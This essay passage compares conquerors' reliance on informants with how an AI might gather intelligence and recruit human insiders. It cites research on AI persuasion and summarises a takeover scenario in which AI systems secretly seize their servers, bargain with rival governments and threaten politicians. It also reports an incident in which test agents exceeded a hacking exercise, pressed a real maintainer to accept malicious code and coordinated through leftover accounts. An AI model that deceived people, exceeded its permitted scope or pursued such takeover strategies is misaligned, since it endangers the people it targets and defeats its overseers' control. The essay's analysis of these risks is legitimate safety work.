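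*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that language models could put parties' positions in the right order even when they got the exact positions wrong. Knowing the order would often be enough for an invader. Cortés could see that Tlaxcala hated Moctezuma more than Cholula did without needing to know how strong that hatred was.

Stating facts is harder for a model than choosing among answers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts that researchers had drawn from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The model scored 90.2 per cent on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 75 per cent of the facts in the collection were accurate. In politics, 27.3 per cent were false, the highest error rate of the seven subjects checked. Eight right and three wrong would give that percentage, so the politics sample may have been tiny,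 and the difference from the other subjects may mean little.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested how language models respond when a user's question about German politics contains a false claim. Only the GPT model rejected such claims when its knowledge was strong and accurate. When their knowledge was weaker, the GPT model and Mistral's model tended to avoid the issue, as a person might to save face. Meta's LLaMA gave mostly vague answers whether its knowledge was strong or weak. The GPT model was unusually ready to reject false claims about the far-right AfD even where it knew little, which looks more like general caution than knowledge.

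The same weakness would matter to an AI collecting political intelligence. Someone with a grudge would feed it false stories, as the Tlaxcalans may have done to Cortés before Cholula, and it would be least likely to question them where it knew least.

All these tests concern one rich country with a large national press, and they mostly measure positions that parties have chosen to publish. A model would presumably do worse on a district council in rural Bihar, where a few stringers cover the politics in Hindi and alliances depend on caste, land and who lent money to whom. Accuracy could drop steeply from national to local politics, and the results for small parties in the German test are at best a rough guide to how much.

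### What a company holds and what one system can see

AI companies also learn things from their users. People paste in contracts, draft resignation letters and ask how to handle a boss who is about to lose his job. Firms and ministries connect models to their mail, calendars and files. Calling this an intelligence network bigger than the East India Company's confuses the records on a company's servers with the information available to one running copy of a model.

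A running copy of an AI model normally has what it absorbed in training, the current conversation, and any files, tools or saved notes that the user or their employer has connected. It does not have other people's conversations. If four hundred officials in an agriculture ministry use the same assistant, one might ask it to soften a letter declining a meeting with the finance ministry, while another asks it to move the minister's lunch with the finance minister for the third time. Anyone who saw both requests would suspect a quarrel, but each copy has only one of them.

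The provider may store both conversations. How long it keeps them and who may read them depend on its policies, the customer's contract and the law. Some providers also train later models on some users' conversations, but training tends to preserve what many people repeat. A later model will probably not retain one remark about a lunch, but it might retain a rumour that hundreds of officials mention.

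The East India Company could compare reports from distant courts once they reached Calcutta. To do the same, an AI would need permission to search a whole ministry's mail, a way for its copies to pass notes to each other, or a break-in at its provider's archive. The first is plausible because organisations do give assistants wide access to their records. With that access, the AI would know a lot about one ministry but have no special knowledge of others.

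### Recent, secret and unwritten knowledge

The seven decisions that depended on informants suggest how much an AI could learn from reading. Three rested on lasting facts that everyone nearby knew: a rich ruler lived inland from Veracruz, Tlaxcala was Moctezuma's enemy, and one bridge joined the two halves of Malacca. Training data would probably contain the modern equivalents. Atahualpa's whereabouts and the mood in Goa were also widely known, but they changed from month to month, so an AI would need current news. The last two decisions depended on secrets, the plot against Siraj ud-Daulah and whatever the Cholulans were planning.

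On this rough count, an AI with a good archive and a news feed could have managed without informants in five of the seven cases. The count is generous to the AI because it assumes that somebody recorded the facts correctly. News sites copy one another, so ten of them can repeat the same mistake, as Albuquerque's informants did about the lord of Goa. Public facts also give an AI no advantage over its opponents, who can read them too.

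The two secrets are a small share of the count, but one of them decided who ruled Bengal. Before Mir Jafar sent his man to Watts, someone who had read every document in Murshidabad would have known that Mir Jafar had married into the old nawab's family and that the new nawab distrusted him. The same could have been true of a dozen officers who stayed loyal, and Watts knew which ones would act against the nawab because those officers told him.

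Officials now often type what they would once have whispered, and an assistant that summarises their messages can see it. This probably leaves fewer secrets unwritten than in 1757. But people who are planning something dangerous have reason to meet in person. Much of what holds a faction together also never appears in messages, because everyone concerned already knows it. Relatives, for example, have no need to write to each other to explain why the family doesn't speak to an uncle. Bayly's "affective knowledge" is largely of this kind.

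An AI would start out knowing more about the general shape of a country's politics than an invader who had just landed on the coast. Insiders would still matter to it for the information needed to tell a real offer from a trap.

### Access

An AI starts in much the same position as the invented captain who had an interpreter and good information but nobody to vouch for him. It can write a faultless letter to a regional governor, with the right titles and the right grievance, because etiquette is one part of access that people write down. It can't tell from the archive who will be in the room when the governor opens the letter. The governor also has no reason to believe an offer from a stranger, let alone from a machine.

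Some systems have more limited access. A model that drafts a minister's correspondence does part of a munshi's job, and recipients pay attention to its letters because they go out under the minister's name. But a munshi also had friends at other courts who gave him information, and people had learned over thirty years how far they could trust him. The drafting model relies on the minister's standing, and it cannot use that standing if he reads a letter and refuses to send it.

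## Could an AI recruit human insiders?

Cortés also began with almost no insiders, but within about six months he had Aguilar, Malintzin and several hundred Cempoalans. An AI that started without insiders might recruit them in the same way. The reply to Kokotajlo therefore holds only if people would refuse to work for an AI or would be of little use to it.

### What an AI could offer

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 podcast interview, Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how AI systems might take over. Shulman's main scenario involves no recruiting. AI systems secretly gain control of the computers they run on, and people go on building them data centres, robots and eventually armies because everything seems to be going well. Human allies matter more if an AI moves sooner, perhaps because it expects a newer system to replace it.

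Shulman thinks such an AI could bargain with countries that had fallen behind in AI and did not trust those ahead. It could offer its services to North Korea, China or Russia in return for workers or a data centre under its control. It could provide some technology that worked immediately, so the government would not have to take everything on trust. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused, or threaten whole countries or individual politicians. Shulman assumes that it would negotiate better than the best human politicians and would have stolen a good deal of private information about the people it was dealing with.

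Shulman supports this with the example of the conquistadors, citing an OpenAI employee who is almost certainly Kokotajlo. Because local people did most of the fighting against the Aztecs, Shulman thinks it plausible that human factions pursuing their own interests would do "much of the work of subjugating humanity". In the discussion after his talk, Kokotajlo said that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native and that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states as soon as Tenochtitlan fell.

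Competition between AI systems could make human allies more valuable. Cortés had Spanish rivals, such as the governor of Cuba. An AI with rivals would have to choose between waiting until it was stronger and acting before another system seized the data centres it wanted. Human allies could make an early attempt look feasible by supplying the labour, premises and official positions that the AI lacked. But an early attempt is more likely to fail, and Cortés came close to failing more than once. Shulman adds that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them much more powerful, for example by improving their weapons. An AI that acted early would therefore need more allies and have less to offer them.

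Patel could not believe that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied, "One might hope that," and listed arguments that the AI could use. Patel's doubt seems reasonable for a whole government, whose members would argue about the offer and might leak it. But the Company won Bengal by dealing with a few frightened men inside the nawab's government, not by persuading the government itself, and an AI could do the same.

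### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI systems can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell anyone whether they were talking to a person.

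The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the non-political chat did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers, with a median of about ten thousand career conversations, shifted it by 6.9 points. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for the AI systems.

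The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade people more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

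The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller act than copying a ministry's files. The participants had signed up to be talked to, risked nothing and had no colleagues or family who would suffer from their choice. They were also talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Someone an AI tried to recruit might talk it over with such a person.

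The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Mir Jafar had to keep his word for eighteen days, from the evening he swore to the treaty until the battle of Plassey, but Cursetji Sait served the Poona Residency for thirty years. An AI might sustain its effect by writing to an informant every morning, but the experiments did not test that.

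### When AI agents wrote to real people

AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks over many steps, have already started sending people unsolicited messages. Jack Parnell, a software developer in England, set up one called ColonistOne to do marketing and gave it an email account. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics between June and September 2026, asking whether results it had produced were new. About 60 researchers replied, fewer than 3%. Some were angry, some told it not to write again, and some tried to break it. One professor complained to Parnell, and the agent wrote to the professor to object.

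Parnell says the agent also made friends with some academics. It costs him $80 to $100 a month to run, so each reply cost roughly six dollars. Cortés needed only one Malintzin, and an AI that can write to thousands of people could tolerate a very low success rate. However, ColonistOne was asking a harmless question. If it had asked for secrets, the professor's complaint would have gone to the police, and every extra letter would have made such a complaint more likely.

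The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered much more hostile approaches in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

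In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files to other people, one of whom suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

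The maintainer counts as an insider here because they could grant access that the agent could not get by itself. But the agent was trying to fool the maintainer and would have had no further use for them after the approval. This is closer to Pizarro's false offers to Atahualpa than to his work with interpreters. One refusal is also weak evidence of how often such an approach would fail.

AISI is cautious about explaining why this happened. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, although agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. It does say that the deception came from pursuing a difficult task, and that nobody had instructed the agents to deceive. An AI would therefore not need a plan for conquest to start looking for people who could give it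 access.

Agents also got help from other agents. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This suggests that some of an AI's insiders might not be human. An outside system might find it easier to get information from the assistant that handles a minister's mail than from the minister's staff. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents with email accounts and stored memories. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information.

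### Other people as an obstacle

The same weakness could work against an AI that recruited people, because its recruits could get information out of it or give it orders of their own. Adam Elkus makes a broader version of this objection in *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He complains that in stories of AI takeover, the AI gets what it asks people for, and only the humans encounter what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, meaning the accidents, bad information and uncooperative people that spoil plans.

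Elkus's main example is Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia's secret services had built local networks that were supposed to supply intelligence, provide collaborators and stir up unrest. Elkus argues that everyone in the chain, from informants to senior officers, told their superiors what they wanted to hear, so Putin badly misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight. The networks failed even though Russia had money, a shared language with many Ukrainians and years to prepare.

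Elkus also expects people to cheat a machine that tried to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. An AI that paid for secrets would attract people selling made-up ones, much as Coronado's obvious interest in gold encouraged the Turk to describe more of it.

This is a good reason to expect an AI's networks to work badly, but invaders sometimes succeeded despite bad networks. Albuquerque eventually took Goa despite false reports that its ruler was dead. An AI could also compare far more reports than Cortés could. Elkus accepts that his objections do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

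But checking information does not reveal who is supplying it. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* describes how, in October 2026, researchers investigated a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, a Chinese mapping service. The researchers advertised a fictitious help service in web text that only machines were likely to notice, and agents began writing to it. One agent confirmed that six place labels matched results it had obtained independently, thanked the researchers, and refused to reveal more about its own system. The check was sensible, but the agent had still told the people tracking it what its task was.

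Shulman concedes part of the sceptics' case. When Patel suggested that superhuman propaganda might destroy a country's morale, Shulman answered that there is "a lot of resistance to persuasion" and that propaganda would be one tool among several. He also thinks an AI conspiracy would be harder to run than any human revolution while developers still controlled the servers, because training would reward the AI for revealing evidence against itself. Each person the AI approached would be a witness it could not retrain or delete. The Cholulan woman who warned Malintzin shows how one person's private motive could expose a plan, although the plan she reported may not have existed.

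### Which old motives would still work?

Money is the inducement that would carry over most easily to an AI. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives an example of the present limits. An agent that did not claim to be human wrote to him that it had a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. That is too little to recruit someone like Mohan Lal, who went to Bukhara. But a company that let an AI hire and pay contractors would give it money to recruit with, and an AI might also raise money by hacking, as Shulman points out North Korea already does. Contractors might never learn that they were working for an AI, whereas the East India Company's news-writers knew who was paying them. This makes recruitment easier but limits what the recruits can contribute. A contractor who thinks he is doing market research will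 not volunteer a warning about an ambush, as the Cempoalans did when they recognised the spies in Cortés's camp.

Protection from an enemy is harder to offer. The Totonacs could see the Spaniards' horses and guns, and the Tlaxcalans had fought the Spaniards before joining them. An AI could demonstrate its power only by using some of it, which would alert the people trying to shut it down. Shulman's lagging governments would have a better reason to cooperate because they could test the technology as soon as they received it, but they would still have to guess how the AI would treat them once it no longer needed them.

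An AI might be good at finding people like Mir Jafar, who feared his ruler and wanted his job, especially if it could read their messages. But they would have more reason than he did to worry about the future. Mir Jafar knew that Clive had an army nearby, and he did not know what the Company would do with him. The Company put him on the throne in 1757 and removed him in 1760, and a general who received a similar offer today could look that up.

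The fate of the Tlaxcalans is more ambiguous. Shulman says that Cortés's allies were all gradually subjugated, while a commenter on Kokotajlo's talk notes that the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status and were treated better than others after the conquest. They were useful to the Spaniards as soldiers and colonists. Patel suggested that the analogy with AI fails here, since much of a conquered territory's value lay in its people, and an AI might not need people. Shulman replied that it depends, and had argued earlier that treating humans well might take very little of an AI's resources. If so, an AI could easily keep its promise to a recruit, but the recruit could not make it do so.

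Conquerors got many of their first interpreters through capture and threats, and Shulman imagines an AI threatening individual leaders with death. An AI would not need captives to teach it a language. For other work, frightened recruits would be unreliable, as Melchor and perhaps Enrique were. A modern official under threat could also go to the police, which neither man could do.

An AI cannot form alliances through marriage, but people can become attached to it. Parnell calls ColonistOne "him", says that they have built up trust since February, and told Hindustan Times that having to shut it down would break his heart. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes agents writing to academics in response to their studies, to ask about consciousness. If some people come to believe that AI systems can suffer, they might help one out of sympathy, as they would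 help a refugee. Probably few people in Mexico or Peru sympathised with the Spaniards before they landed. Sympathy may be the one motive that an AI could use more effectively than a conquistador could, although someone who sympathises with an AI would not necessarily help it harm other people.

Alliances also worked partly because both sides had something to lose. The Tlaxcalans had some hold over Cortés because he depended on them, and they could have killed him when he retreated to them after the Mexica drove him out. Shulman expects that an AI might care little about losing any single copy of itself, so an ally could not hold one hostage. A government that housed the AI's only data centre could still switch it off, which would give the government some power to enforce a bargain until the AI had copied itself elsewhere.
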